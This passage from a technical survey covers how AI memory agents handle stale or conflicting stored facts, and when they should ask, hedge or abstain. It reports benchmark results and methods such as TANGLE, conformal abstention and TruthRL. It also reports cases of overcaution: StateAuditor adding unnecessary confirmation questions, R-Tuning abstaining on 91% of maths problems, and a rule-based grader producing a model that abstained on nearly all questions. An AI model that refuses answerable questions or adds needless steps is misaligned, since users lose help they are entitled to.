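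In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios. The model read about 5,700 tokens of search results for each question and scored 39.5% overall. On Type I scenarios, this newer model was still weak on premise questions, passing only 21.5% of them, compared with 61.5% of direct questions and 63.5% of task questions. Its overall score isn't comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%, because Gemini read the whole history, while Sun and He's search found both the old and new statements only 58% of the time.

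Sun and He then added StateAuditor, which checks a draft reply before the user sees it. A common way to check a draft is to list its claims and compare each with the evidence. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this common method caught the stale fact in 88% of tests on direct questions and 100% on premise questions, but only 38% on task questions. A reply to a task question can rely on a stale fact without stating it. For example, a weekend plan can suggest Seattle cafés without saying that the user lives in Seattle.

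StateAuditor therefore also lists the facts that have changed and tests whether the draft fits the current value of each. Before a proposed change can trigger a repair, ordinary code checks that both quotations come from the memory store and that the new one has a later date. The code can't check whether the new statement replaces the old one, so it wouldn't settle the scorpion case.

StateAuditor raised the overall score from 39.5% to 73.6%, and scores on task questions rose to 80.5% for Type I and 75.5% for Type II. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and part of the system, but the Gemini judge from the original benchmark gave almost the same overall score, 73.8%.

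Sun and He also tested StateAuditor on examples with no conflict, which STALE leaves out. The full version rewrote 80% of these replies, mostly to add a question asking the user to confirm something. Model judges rated between 56% and 94% of these additions unnecessary. A version that repairs stale facts but doesn't add such questions rewrote only 3% of the replies and scored 72.3% on STALE, 1.3 points below the full version. For most assistants, avoiding that many needless questions is worth the slightly lower score, and Sun and He recommend this version wherever unnecessary questions are a problem.

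### When the right answer is "uncertain"

In STALE, the agent must infer that a broken leg affects a commute. In *MEME*, a benchmark by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (May 2026), the user states such dependencies explicitly. This avoids the scorpion problem, because the right answer follows from what the user said. MEME has 100 episodes of about 35,000 tokens each and 694 questions, and it uses invented names so that models can't answer from training.

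In its Cascade questions, the user gives a rule for the new value. For example, the user says they would switch to a certain medicine if diagnosed with high blood pressure, and later reports the diagnosis. The agent should then name the new medicine. In Absence questions, the user says that a fact depends on something else but gives no replacement. Suppose the user says their commute takes 40 minutes but would change if they moved, and they later move. The commute time is now unknown, and the right answer is "uncertain".

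A system gets credit only if it also gave the right answer before the change. Otherwise, a system that had stored nothing could do well on Absence by always saying "uncertain". Six memory systems running on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 3% on Cascade and 1% on Absence:

| | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six memory systems | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole episode | 5% | 35% |
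| Text file maintained by Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 given only the relevant facts | 60% | 81% |

The 1% may exaggerate the problem, because five of the six systems used an answer prompt that asked only for the value, which may discourage "uncertain" as a reply. The Absence score rose to 37% for Mem0 and 41% for a plain similarity search when the prompt told the model to find the rule and check whether its source had changed. But the same prompt lowered the similarity search's score from 95% to 55% on repeating a stored fact word for word. It also gave the model the solution procedure, so Jung and colleagues treat it as a diagnosis and not a practical fix.

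The prompt did little for systems whose search hadn't returned the change. In the episode that Jung and colleagues traced, Graphiti had stored the rule, the old value and the change, but its search returned only the rule and the old value. Retrieving more records helped somewhat on Absence, where a keyword search reached 25% with 20 records and Claude Sonnet 4 as the reader. In 84% of the Absence failures that remained with 20 or 40 records, the prompt contained both the rule and the change.

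The best memory result came from a simple text file that Claude Opus 4.7 maintained. Opus wrote a note beside each dependent fact, naming the fact it depended on. When a change arrived, Opus looked for these notes and updated the dependent facts. The reader, Claude Sonnet 4, could then find the updated fact in a single record. Opus didn't help Mem0 or Graphiti in the same way, because those systems break statements into short facts and lose the "this depends on" wording. The method cost about 70 times as much as the same file with GPT-4.1 mini, and the test covered only 20 episodes.

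### Memories that need verification

The notes in Opus's file link facts to each other, and a memory system can also build such links into its structure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use a graph that records which memories support others and which decisions used them. Each memory has one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded.

Suppose an agent has stored a record that Hotel X is available, a recommendation based on that record, and a booking plan based on the recommendation. It then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the availability record as superseded and follows the links to the records that depend on it, marking the recommendation "needs verification" and the plan "historical only". A similar record about another hotel stays active because no link connects it to the change. All the original text stays in the store so the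 agent can use it to answer questions about the past.

Before PACMI answers, a separate check looks for outdated facts that the question assumes and adds the correction to the prompt. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the next best system, an imitation of the A-MEM memory system. The whole difference came from questions that assume an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97% and the imitation 71%.

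The premise check explains most of this result. Without it, PACMI got 50 of the 100 premise questions wrong instead of 3. When it did not follow the links, it made 11 errors over all 300 questions instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case has only six old memories and one new piece of evidence, and the model is given five of these seven. These five therefore included the new evidence 98.7% of the time, and the model could often correct the old facts without any labels.

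Following implications matters more when the model has to infer them. In Xiong and colleagues' test on Type II scenarios, removing the step that looks for implied changes lowered the score from 52.3% to 26.5%. PACMI didn't have to find its links because they were supplied with the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who acknowledge that building them from ordinary conversation is an unsolved problem. Most of the competing systems had no such information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the answers.

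PACMI's "needs verification" state resembles CUPMem's "unknown" label, but it doesn't make the agent abstain. It only ranks the memory slightly below active ones in the search results. A recommendation for the sold-out hotel could still reach the model, and the benchmark doesn't separately score whether the agent verifies such a memory before using it.

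## Conflicts that the stored evidence cannot settle: the TANGLE benchmark

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* introduced the TANGLE benchmark in August 2026. It contains 541 conflicts in which no memory is out of date, unlike those in StaleBench and STALE, where the agent has to work out which version of a fact is outdated. Each case gives an agent some memories about one person and a request that leaves out the fact needed to choose between those memories.

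### Why the newest record may be no better

Greg, a seasonal wildfire firefighter, asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster. The agent's memories of him seem to conflict because he decides whether to drink based on what he has to do the next day. He usually drinks moderately on Friday and Saturday nights and not on weeknights, but he drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off and turned down drinks on a Friday before an early equipment check. His most recent choice reflects his schedule at that time, and his request doesn't mention what he has to do tomorrow. This is a context-partitioned conflict, in which each memory is right in its own context and the request doesn't say which context applies.

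Ethan, a retired accountant, wants a simple way to track his budget. He once logged every expense for about three weeks, then gave up and just checked his bank balance each week. He went back to detailed logging twice, for about two weeks and then for ten days. In a behaviour-oscillation conflict like this, the newest record describes only the latest phase, which may end as the earlier ones did.

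Elena, a nurse, needs medicine instructions for her daughter's daycare. A clinic record rules out ibuprofen. Elena says the pediatrician advised alternating it with acetaminophen, and she suspects that the clinic mixed in the record of a child with a similar name. The pharmacy's history shows repeated ibuprofen purchases, which fits her account but doesn't prove that a doctor approved them. This is a source-contradiction conflict, and a newer copy of the clinic's record wouldn't settle it because the copy would repeat any error in the original.

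### How the test works

A language model wrote memories covering 46 aspects of life, such as sleep, custody and insurance, based on profiles of 40 invented people. The set has 193 context conflicts, 121 oscillations and 227 source conflicts. Each case has 8 to 11 core memories and six distractors, which concern the same area of life but don't help explain the conflict. The agent gets all the memories for a case as one shuffled list without exact dates.

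In the oracle track, the agent receives this curated list directly. In the pipeline track, a memory system first has to extract the memories from months of simulated chats. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, grade each reply from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, so the maximum is 20. For a context conflict like Greg's, the ends of the scales are roughly these:

| | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | Same advice for every situation | Matches each main context to what the user does in it |
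| Explaining it | Doesn't consider which context applies | Weighs several possible contexts |
| Confidence | Advises as if the context were obvious | Gives conditional advice for the main contexts |
| Asking | Asks nothing | Asks for the missing fact and explains how it would change the advice |
| Faithfulness | Bases the main advice on invented facts | Makes only claims that the memories support |

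For 62 source conflicts about medicine, care and authorization, the judges also label the reply safe, partly safe or unsafe. This label doesn't count toward the total.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

TANGLE tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o. Even with the curated memories, the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. Context conflicts were easiest, averaging 14.8 from GPT-5.4 and 15.0 from Opus. Source conflicts averaged 11.9 and 11.6 respectively, and oscillations 10.8 and 10.1.

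All five models scored lowest on asking. The gap is clear in a smaller experiment that used 60 cases, split evenly across the three types, and also varied the number of distractors. The faithfulness scores below are derived from the totals.

| | GPT-5.4 judge, no distractors | GPT-5.4 judge, six distractors | Opus judge, no distractors | Opus judge, six distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.17 | 3.02 |
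| Explaining | 2.88 | 2.73 | 2.47 | 2.27 |
| Confidence | 2.12 | 2.02 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Asking | 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Faithfulness | 3.16 | 3.07 | 3.67 | 3.44 |
| Total | 13.26 | 12.63 | 13.35 | 12.48 |

Distractors lowered the total by less than a point. The difference between noticing and asking was at least 1.3 points in every column.

A 3 for noticing and a 3 for asking may not represent equally good work, so the gap between the scores depends partly on how the team defined the scales. The scale definitions make it harder to explain the results for the oscillation cases, where replies averaged only 0.65 to 0.69 for asking. A question that touches even part of what is unresolved earns a 2, so at most about a third of those replies can have included one. The same replies scored about 3.5 for faithfulness, so a model could recount Ethan's three failed attempts accurately and still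 recommend a fourth.

The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models to "respond naturally as if you know the user well", which does little to encourage questions. But models also tend to pick a side when a test explicitly lets them abstain. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information and included "Can't be answered" among the possible answers. Most models still chose one of the conflicting answers in most cases, although they had too little information to determine which was correct. Telling them where each claim came from made little difference for most models.

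### Conflicts that disappear during extraction

For the pipeline track, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the same memories into chats, with about 64 sessions and 48,000 tokens per person. Four memory systems then processed the chats. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

When a system preserved the whole conflict, the models noticed and explained it about equally well, whichever system supplied the memories. Both scores fell for every system when part of the conflict was missing. The TANGLE paper concludes that extraction is the main bottleneck in the pipeline. These results support that conclusion for noticing and explaining conflicts, but not overall, because the models asked too few questions even with perfect memories.

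The lost information often looks unimportant by itself. A store might keep a plant supervisor's latest preference, which is to walk alone and not track his walks, but lose the earlier periods when he used a shared app and a log on the fridge. The agent can still give sensible advice about walking, but it has no reason to suspect that the preference won't last. Likewise, if a store keeps the clinic's instruction and drops Elena's objection, the agent sees one clear rule and has no reason to abstain.

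Replacing old values when writing new ones worked well in StaleBench, where each new value superseded the last, but it would leave Ethan's store with only his latest habit. A system can avoid this loss by marking old records as inactive, provided that a search can still return them when a question depends on the pattern.

### A policy that chooses what to do

The team also tried fixed rules on the curated memories. Rules that chose the newest behaviour, the majority preference or the highest-ranked source always produced one answer, even though no single answer was justified. Majority voting was often close to arbitrary because 28.0% of the context conflicts were ties and 71.5% had a margin of at most one memory. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts. Rules that always ask or always give conditional advice avoid a false choice, but they don't adapt to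 the case.

The team's alternative, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy (CAAP), makes two calls to the same language model:

(z, a) = π_dec(M, q)

r = π_real(M, q, z, a)

Here M is the visible memories and q is the request. The first call writes a short note z on what is uncertain and chooses an action a. The second call writes the reply r to fit that action. The model can choose from six actions:

- **Commit** to one recommendation.
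- **Conditionalize**, which means giving separate advice for each possible situation.
- **Clarify** by asking the user for the missing fact.
- **Verify** a disputed claim with someone who can confirm it.
- **Defer** the decision.
- Suggest a **reversible trial**, a small step that is easy to undo.

The paper's overview diagram also mentions preserving evidence. The assistant should both preserve evidence and verify in the case of Amina, a shop owner who wants to know whether her bank account is a business account. Two bank representatives told her that it is, but her accountant has a printed summary that classes it as personal. Two spoken assurances don't outweigh a document just because there are two of them, so the assistant should keep both claims on record and suggest that she ask the bank for a written statement.

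CAAP instructs the model to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would be more serious. The model isn't told which type of conflict it faces. Sonnet 5 nevertheless suggested reversible trials in 68% of oscillation cases, gave conditional advice in 52% of context cases and chose verification in 74% of source cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to one recommendation in 37% of oscillation cases and 40% of source cases, even though the other actions were available.

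With GPT-5.4 as the judge, CAAP improved how well all three tested models matched their confidence to the evidence. Sonnet 5 also covered more of the unresolved points. GPT-4o asked better questions and kept closer to the memories. Gemini's questions got worse, which left its total almost unchanged. Some of the improvement may come from the list of actions, because it includes behaviour that the judges reward. TANGLE has no control cases with a clear answer, so it can't measure how often CAAP would make a model hold back unnecessarily.

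### Conditional answer, question or "I don't know"?

Suppose Greg asks whether he should have a beer tonight, and he has the next day off 70% of the time when he asks. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, answering yes has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Answering "I don't know" scores zero, but it leaves out useful information that is in the store, namely the rule Greg follows.

The agent could instead reply: "If you have duty or an early start tomorrow, you normally don't drink. If you're off, you normally have a moderate amount." This answer is right in either case, and Greg only has to check his roster, so it is worth almost the full point. It also covers the rest of the season, which is what he asks about in the actual TANGLE case, while asking him about tomorrow would settle only one evening.

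A conditional answer works here because Greg can find out which condition applies, and the memories support the advice for both. If the agent has to act, for instance by ordering drinks for him, it should ask him instead. It should also ask when there are so many possible situations that a conditional answer would be long and confusing.

Elena can't resolve her conflict with a conditional answer such as "If the clinic is right, avoid ibuprofen; if you are right, it's fine", which would probably leave her doing what she already does. The agent should suggest that the pediatrician and the daycare compare their records, and give no new instruction about ibuprofen until they have. It can still help her keep track of dose times across her night shifts.

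Ethan can't tell in advance whether he will keep up a new system, so asking him to predict it wouldn't help much. The agent can ask what made detailed logging a burden and then suggest a small experiment, such as keeping his weekly balance check and tracking only healthcare costs for two weeks.

An agent that presents both sides of a conflict should keep them separate. Selene, who has kidney disease, wants a weekly schedule. Some stored memories put her dialysis on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, and others put it on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons. She couldn't follow a calendar that combined the two, even if it looked thorough. The agent should confirm the treatment days before it builds a schedule around them.

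A plain "I don't know" is the right reply when the memories support no useful advice under any condition. If Greg asked whether he could drink alcohol while taking a new medicine, his usual rule about duty wouldn't answer that. The agent should say it has no information about the medicine and suggest asking a pharmacist.

### Is a model judge good enough?

TANGLE's cases have no correct answer, so the scores depend on the grading rules and on the models that apply them. The two judges' totals agreed fairly well across 2,705 replies, with a correlation of 0.84. Two people also applied the rules to a reference set of 556 records. They gave the same score 59.1% of the time and came within one point 85.8% of the time, though two people choosing at random on a five-step scale would come within one point 52% of the time. The weighted kappa of 0.71 corrects for chance, so it is better evidence that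 people can apply the rules consistently.

Neither comparison checks the judges' scores against human judgments. Two language models can agree closely because both give higher scores to, for example, long replies that mention every memory. The scoring rules also reward thoroughness. A reply that only asks Greg whether he is on duty tomorrow would lose points for not explaining his pattern, though he might prefer that reply.

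The judges can also disagree about whether a reply improved. In one example, Riley, a student, keeps restarting and dropping the same piano practice routine. When the team added six distractors, GPT-4o's reply gained personal details such as pop arrangements and printed fingering guides, but still had no question about why the routine kept failing. GPT-5.4 raised the reply's total score from 8 to 11, while Opus lowered it from 9 to 7.

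These weaknesses make small differences between models unreliable. The broad result that models rarely ask the question that matters is more reliable, because both judges found it and the lowest scores on that scale have a fairly concrete meaning.

### Five biased sources and a known answer

A simulation can avoid the need for a judge by fixing the truth in advance. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) simulated 30 days in the lives of invented people and computed the correct answers from the simulated events. Their benchmark, which the TANGLE paper calls SelectiveQA, combines 18 questions, 480 people and four random versions, for a total of 34,560 cases.

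The system receives only a profile, a planner, daily self-reports, a log of payments and work hours, and data from a wearable device, not the events themselves. Each source is unreliable in its own way. The planner is optimistic, for instance, and the self-reports exaggerate sleep and exercise but understate work. The system picks one of three or four answers or skips the question.

The best method learns each source's habits from people whose true answers are known. In its basic form, it calculates the probability of an answer v as

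P(v | reports) ∝ P(v) · Π C_s[v, m_s]

Here m_s is the report from source s, and C_s[v, m_s] is how often that source gives this report when v is true. The product runs over all sources with a report. If people often report "70% or more" when the truth is lower, the formula gives that self-report less weight. The full method also accounts for different kinds of people, such as those whose habits changed during the month. It skips a question when the two most probable answers are too close in probability. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for this on a separate group of people.

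The table compares this method with the best single source for each question and with three language models that received written hints about each source's bias. The last column gives the estimated score per 100 questions, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

| | Accuracy with no skipping | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned method | 80.3% | 78.3% | 85.3% | about 32 |
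| Best single source | 77.3% | 82.9% | 80.8% | about 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 95.4% | 71.0% | about −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 99.2% | 70.4% | about −18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.9% | 100% | 56.9% | about −72 |

The language models almost never skipped, and skipping barely improved their accuracy. Most of the difference between them and the learned method came from how they weighed the sources rather than from how they read them. When GPT-5.4 and the learned method received the same structured values, taken directly from the sources, GPT-5.4 scored 73.5% and the learned method 82.3%.

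The comparison favours the learned method in two ways. It trained on 216 people with known answers, which a real assistant would rarely have. It also had an adjustable threshold, while the language models could only answer or skip. In a smaller run with three worked examples per question, GPT-5.4 skipped 2.6% of questions. It would have got only 46.4% of those right, compared with 75.4% overall. It could identify some of the hard questions, so a confidence score with a tuned threshold might have helped it.

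The learned method skipped some questions, which lost it about 13 or 14 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 8 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, skipping raises the total score when a wrong answer loses more than roughly 1.6 points.

One of the questions that the learned method skipped, despite favouring the right answer, was about an accountant who had cooked 52 of 92 meals at home, or 57%. The profile pointed to the correct range, 40% to 69%, but the planner, the self-reports and the payment log all pointed to 70% or more, so a majority vote was wrong. The learned method skipped the question because the correct range's lead over the next answer was 0.30, below the threshold of 0.39. A person might have preferred to hear "probably between 40% and 69%, although your own reports suggest more", but SelectiveQA cannot give credit for that reply.

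## Methods for deciding when to hold back: thresholds, rewards and a memory gate

In SelectiveQA, the learned method skipped a question when the probabilities of its top two answers were too close. A language-model agent also needs a confidence score before a developer can set a threshold. The usual scores depend heavily on how clearly the records point to an answer, so a stale record that clearly supports one answer can still produce a high score.

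### How to turn a model's confidence into a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Models often overstate their confidence, but training can help. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, describe a method called RLCR, which gives each answer this reward:

y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%, and the model's expected score is highest when c equals its true chance of being right. The model still answers every question, so the developer has to decide which answers to withhold.

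Another possible score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token it writes. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, review evidence that this score works well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for long answers, where each extra token lowers the product whether or not the answer is true.

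A developer can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how many answers agree. This requires recognizing that "12 Mill Lane" and "the house on Mill Lane" mean the same thing, which a language model can do.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, turns the samples into a measure of spread. It groups answers by meaning and calculates

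H = −Σ p(m) · ln p(m)

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If all ten answers give Mill Lane, H is 0. If five give Mill Lane, three give Harbour Street and two say there is no address, H is about 1.03. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that entropy describes the whole set of answers, while the agent has to decide whether to give one particular answer. They therefore count how many samples match that answer.

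### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose a user has moved, but the reader receives only her old record, "home address: 12 Mill Lane". If the developer asks for her address ten times, the reader will probably give Mill Lane each time. Agreement would then be perfect and semantic entropy zero, and the token probabilities and stated confidence would likely be high too.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't detect a wrong answer when the model is completely sure of it. An agent with a memory normally gives such an answer when it correctly reads a stale record. A model that reads more accurately doesn't help, because it will repeat an outdated address even more reliably.

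In the earlier formula for a stored address, p(T) = 0.95 · e^(−0.15T), 0.95 is the chance that the reader gives the right address when the record is current. The factor e^(−0.15T) is the chance that the record is still current, which falls to 0.74 after two years. Agreement can help to estimate the first factor but contains no information about the second.

Agreement between samples can be more useful when a search returns both an old and a new version of a fact, but the samples may still all pick the same version. In StaleBench, Qwen2.5-14B mostly repeated whichever statement came last, so ten runs of the same prompt would probably agree. Shuffling the statements between runs should expose the conflict, but this requires more than one record.

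### Evidence that a fact still holds

To judge whether a record is current, the agent needs its age and some idea of how fast that kind of fact changes. A date of birth recorded two years ago is still current, while a note from the same day about where the user is having lunch is useless. The source also matters, since an address the user stated deserves more trust than one a model guessed from an email signature.

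The assistant should measure a stored fact's age from the last time something outside the memory store confirmed it, such as a message from the user saying that a parcel arrived. The assistant's own note that it shipped the parcel doesn't count as confirmation.

The estimate can also account for later events. After two years, the chance that the user still lives at Mill Lane is 74%, or odds of about 2.9 to 1. Suppose she now asks how to register with a doctor in another city, and people who have moved are ten times as likely to ask this as people who haven't. The odds fall to about 0.29 to 1, a 22% chance that she still lives there, while the reader's confidence in what the record contains stays the same.

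*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) uses one kind of later event, the arrival of a record that replaces an earlier one. Its method, RD-Forget, identifies which records replace others and uses this to decide which entries the reader may see for a given question. The original history stays in the store. The method can't help if the user has moved but no record mentions it.

### A threshold from 200 past questions

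Once the agent has a score, the developer can choose a threshold by testing it on questions with known answers. Conformal methods do this in a way that gives a statistical guarantee. In the version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the agent answers when its score is at least λ and abstains otherwise. The developer sets a limit α on the share of all questions that the agent answers wrongly, then picks the lowest λ for which

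(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of test questions in the calibration set, and W(λ) is the number of them that the agent answers wrongly at threshold λ. The lowest acceptable threshold gives the highest coverage.

With 200 questions and a limit of 5%, the agent can give at most nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1) / 201 is 4.98% and (10 + 1) / 201 is 5.47%. The table illustrates the choice with made-up results. The score is the number of samples out of ten that match the answer.

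| Lowest score answered | Answered | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 46 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 170 | 25 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 150 | 14 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 134 | 9 | 4.98% |
| 9 | 112 | 5 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 85 | 2 | 1.5% |

The developer should choose a threshold of 8, which gives a coverage of 67%.

The added 1 allows for the next question, whose result is not yet known. In outline, if the agent got that question wrong, there would be at most 10 wrong answers among 201 questions. If the new question is no different from the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the 10, so the chance that the agent gets it wrong is at most 10 in 201.

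The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the agent abstains. In the example, 9 of the 134 answers are wrong, so the error rate among answers is 6.7%. An agent that answered only 20 of the 200 questions could get 9 of them wrong and still meet the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count errors as a share of all questions because raising the threshold can never increase that share, whereas the error rate among answers can rise if the higher threshold removes mostly right answers.

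The guarantee is also an average over many calibration sets, and an unlucky set could produce a threshold with an error rate above 5%. A developer who wants 90% confidence that a particular threshold meets the limit needs a stricter rule. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution allows five wrong answers instead of nine, which would raise the threshold in the table to 9 and lower coverage to 56%. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, adds 7.6 percentage points to the observed error rate at this sample size, so no threshold could meet a 5% limit.

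Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method with a Gemini Pro model on short and long answers, and report that it kept the error rate within the limit. On the dataset with long answers, it abstained less often than methods that used token probabilities. The guarantee also depends on correct grading. A language model graded the long answers, and a manual check of 100 responses found four grading mistakes. The researchers calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one.

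Later work has extended the method. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows how to set the thresholds for abstaining and for matching answers from a single calibration set. *Learning When to Remember* also cites work by Tayebati and colleagues (2025) on learning abstention policies that adapt to the level of risk.

### When the store changes after calibration

The argument about the 201st question requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if all 201 are picked at random from the same source, but it may not hold if the memory store changes over time.

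Suppose all 200 calibration questions ask for addresses that users gave three months earlier. The reader copies every address correctly and scores 10 out of 10 each time. If users move 0.15 times a year on average, about 3.7% of the addresses, or 7 of the 200, are stale. Since 8 / 201 is 4.0%, the rule lets the agent answer everything. If the developer keeps this threshold for another two years and nobody confirms the addresses, about 29% of them will be stale, but each will still score 10 out of 10.

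A score that includes the age of the record would work better. As the addresses aged, more of them would score below the threshold, and the agent would abstain more often instead of making more errors. The formal guarantee would still not hold, because the new questions would no longer resemble the calibration set. The developer would have to recalibrate regularly with recent questions and check each answer against the user's present situation, because the addresses in an old answer key also go out of date.

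The questions should also come from many users. If all 200 come from ten people and one of them has moved, 20 answers could be wrong for the same reason. Users who ignore a request to confirm their address may well be more likely to have moved than those who reply.

### TruthRL: one point for right, none for abstaining, minus one for wrong

Training can teach a model when to abstain, whereas a threshold leaves the model unchanged. Wei and colleagues train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

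TruthRL trains the model with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose the responses to one question are a mix of wrong answers and "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under TruthRL's reward, the abstentions score above average and become more likely.

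Under Wei and colleagues' formula, a group of responses discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, though they say one right answer is enough. For example, a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions has an average reward of −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and training encourages them. The model should therefore learn to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%.

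They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave them retrieved documents. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL halved the wrong answers but lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 times the credit for a right one.

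Wei and colleagues don't separate justified abstentions from unnecessary ones, but judging by several of their comparisons, the model trained with TruthRL probably withheld some answers it could have got right, and did so more often on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Across four test sets, three of which the model had not trained on, right answers fell from 52.2% with the right-or-wrong reward to 44.4% with TruthRL, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

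R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, can make the model abstain on many questions it could have answered. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of questions and got 2.4% right, while the model without this training got 83.0% right. TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

The choice of grader can also make a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions, and its published scores imply that it got none right. A simple rule can reject correct answers that are worded differently, so training would rarely reward the model for answering.

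### The reward for abstaining depends on the task

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) / 2. The last two columns of the table give the score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points and an abstention scores zero.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
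|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that zero is the best choice and that a positive reward encourages too much abstention. This holds for their main score, which uses a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, as in the parcel example, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining does best. It gave up 6.1 points of right answers to avoid 3.6 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile for a shipping label but not for a quiz. A developer should therefore decide how heavily to penalize errors before choosing the reward.

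*TIAR* (2026) criticizes TruthRL for fixing the threshold at 50% however hard the question is. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts succeed: 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This gives the model a stronger reason to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones. But abstaining still becomes the better choice only when the success rate falls below 50%. An agent that needs to be 75% sure before it ships a parcel would need a different reward.

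*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method that lets a model abstain at any point while it is reasoning. Abstaining ends the attempt, passes the question to a fallback and earns a fixed reward set by the developer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the reward for abstaining is 0.75, the model should continue only while its chance of success is above 75%. An assistant's fallback could be to ask the user a question.

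### Training agents that search or remember

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies this kind of training to agents that search for evidence before they answer. Developers mostly train these agents with a right-or-wrong reward, which encourages them to guess.

Rewards used to train agents with memory can also favor a wrong guess over "I don't know". In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from stored conversations, including some from LongMemEval. Most of the reward depends on how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, with a small bonus for using the right format. If the reference is "12 Mill Lane", the wrong answer "40 Mill Lane" earns 0.67 for shared words, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

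At first, He and colleagues had rewarded only exact matches. Their hardware could fit just four responses per question, and usually all four failed to match and earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Rewarding shared words solved this. Scoring abstentions above wrong answers might also have helped, if the model sometimes abstained.

*Mem-π* comes closer to training an agent to hold back a memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-π*, trained a separate memory model that either writes a short hint for an agent or abstains and leaves the agent to work alone. For each training task, the agent makes one attempt without a hint and several attempts with different hints. The memory model then learns from the difference

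Δ = V(no hint) − V(hint)

where each V is the average reward. If the attempt without a hint succeeds and 40% of the attempts with hints do, Δ is 0.6 (ignoring a small charge for long hints), and training makes abstention more likely.

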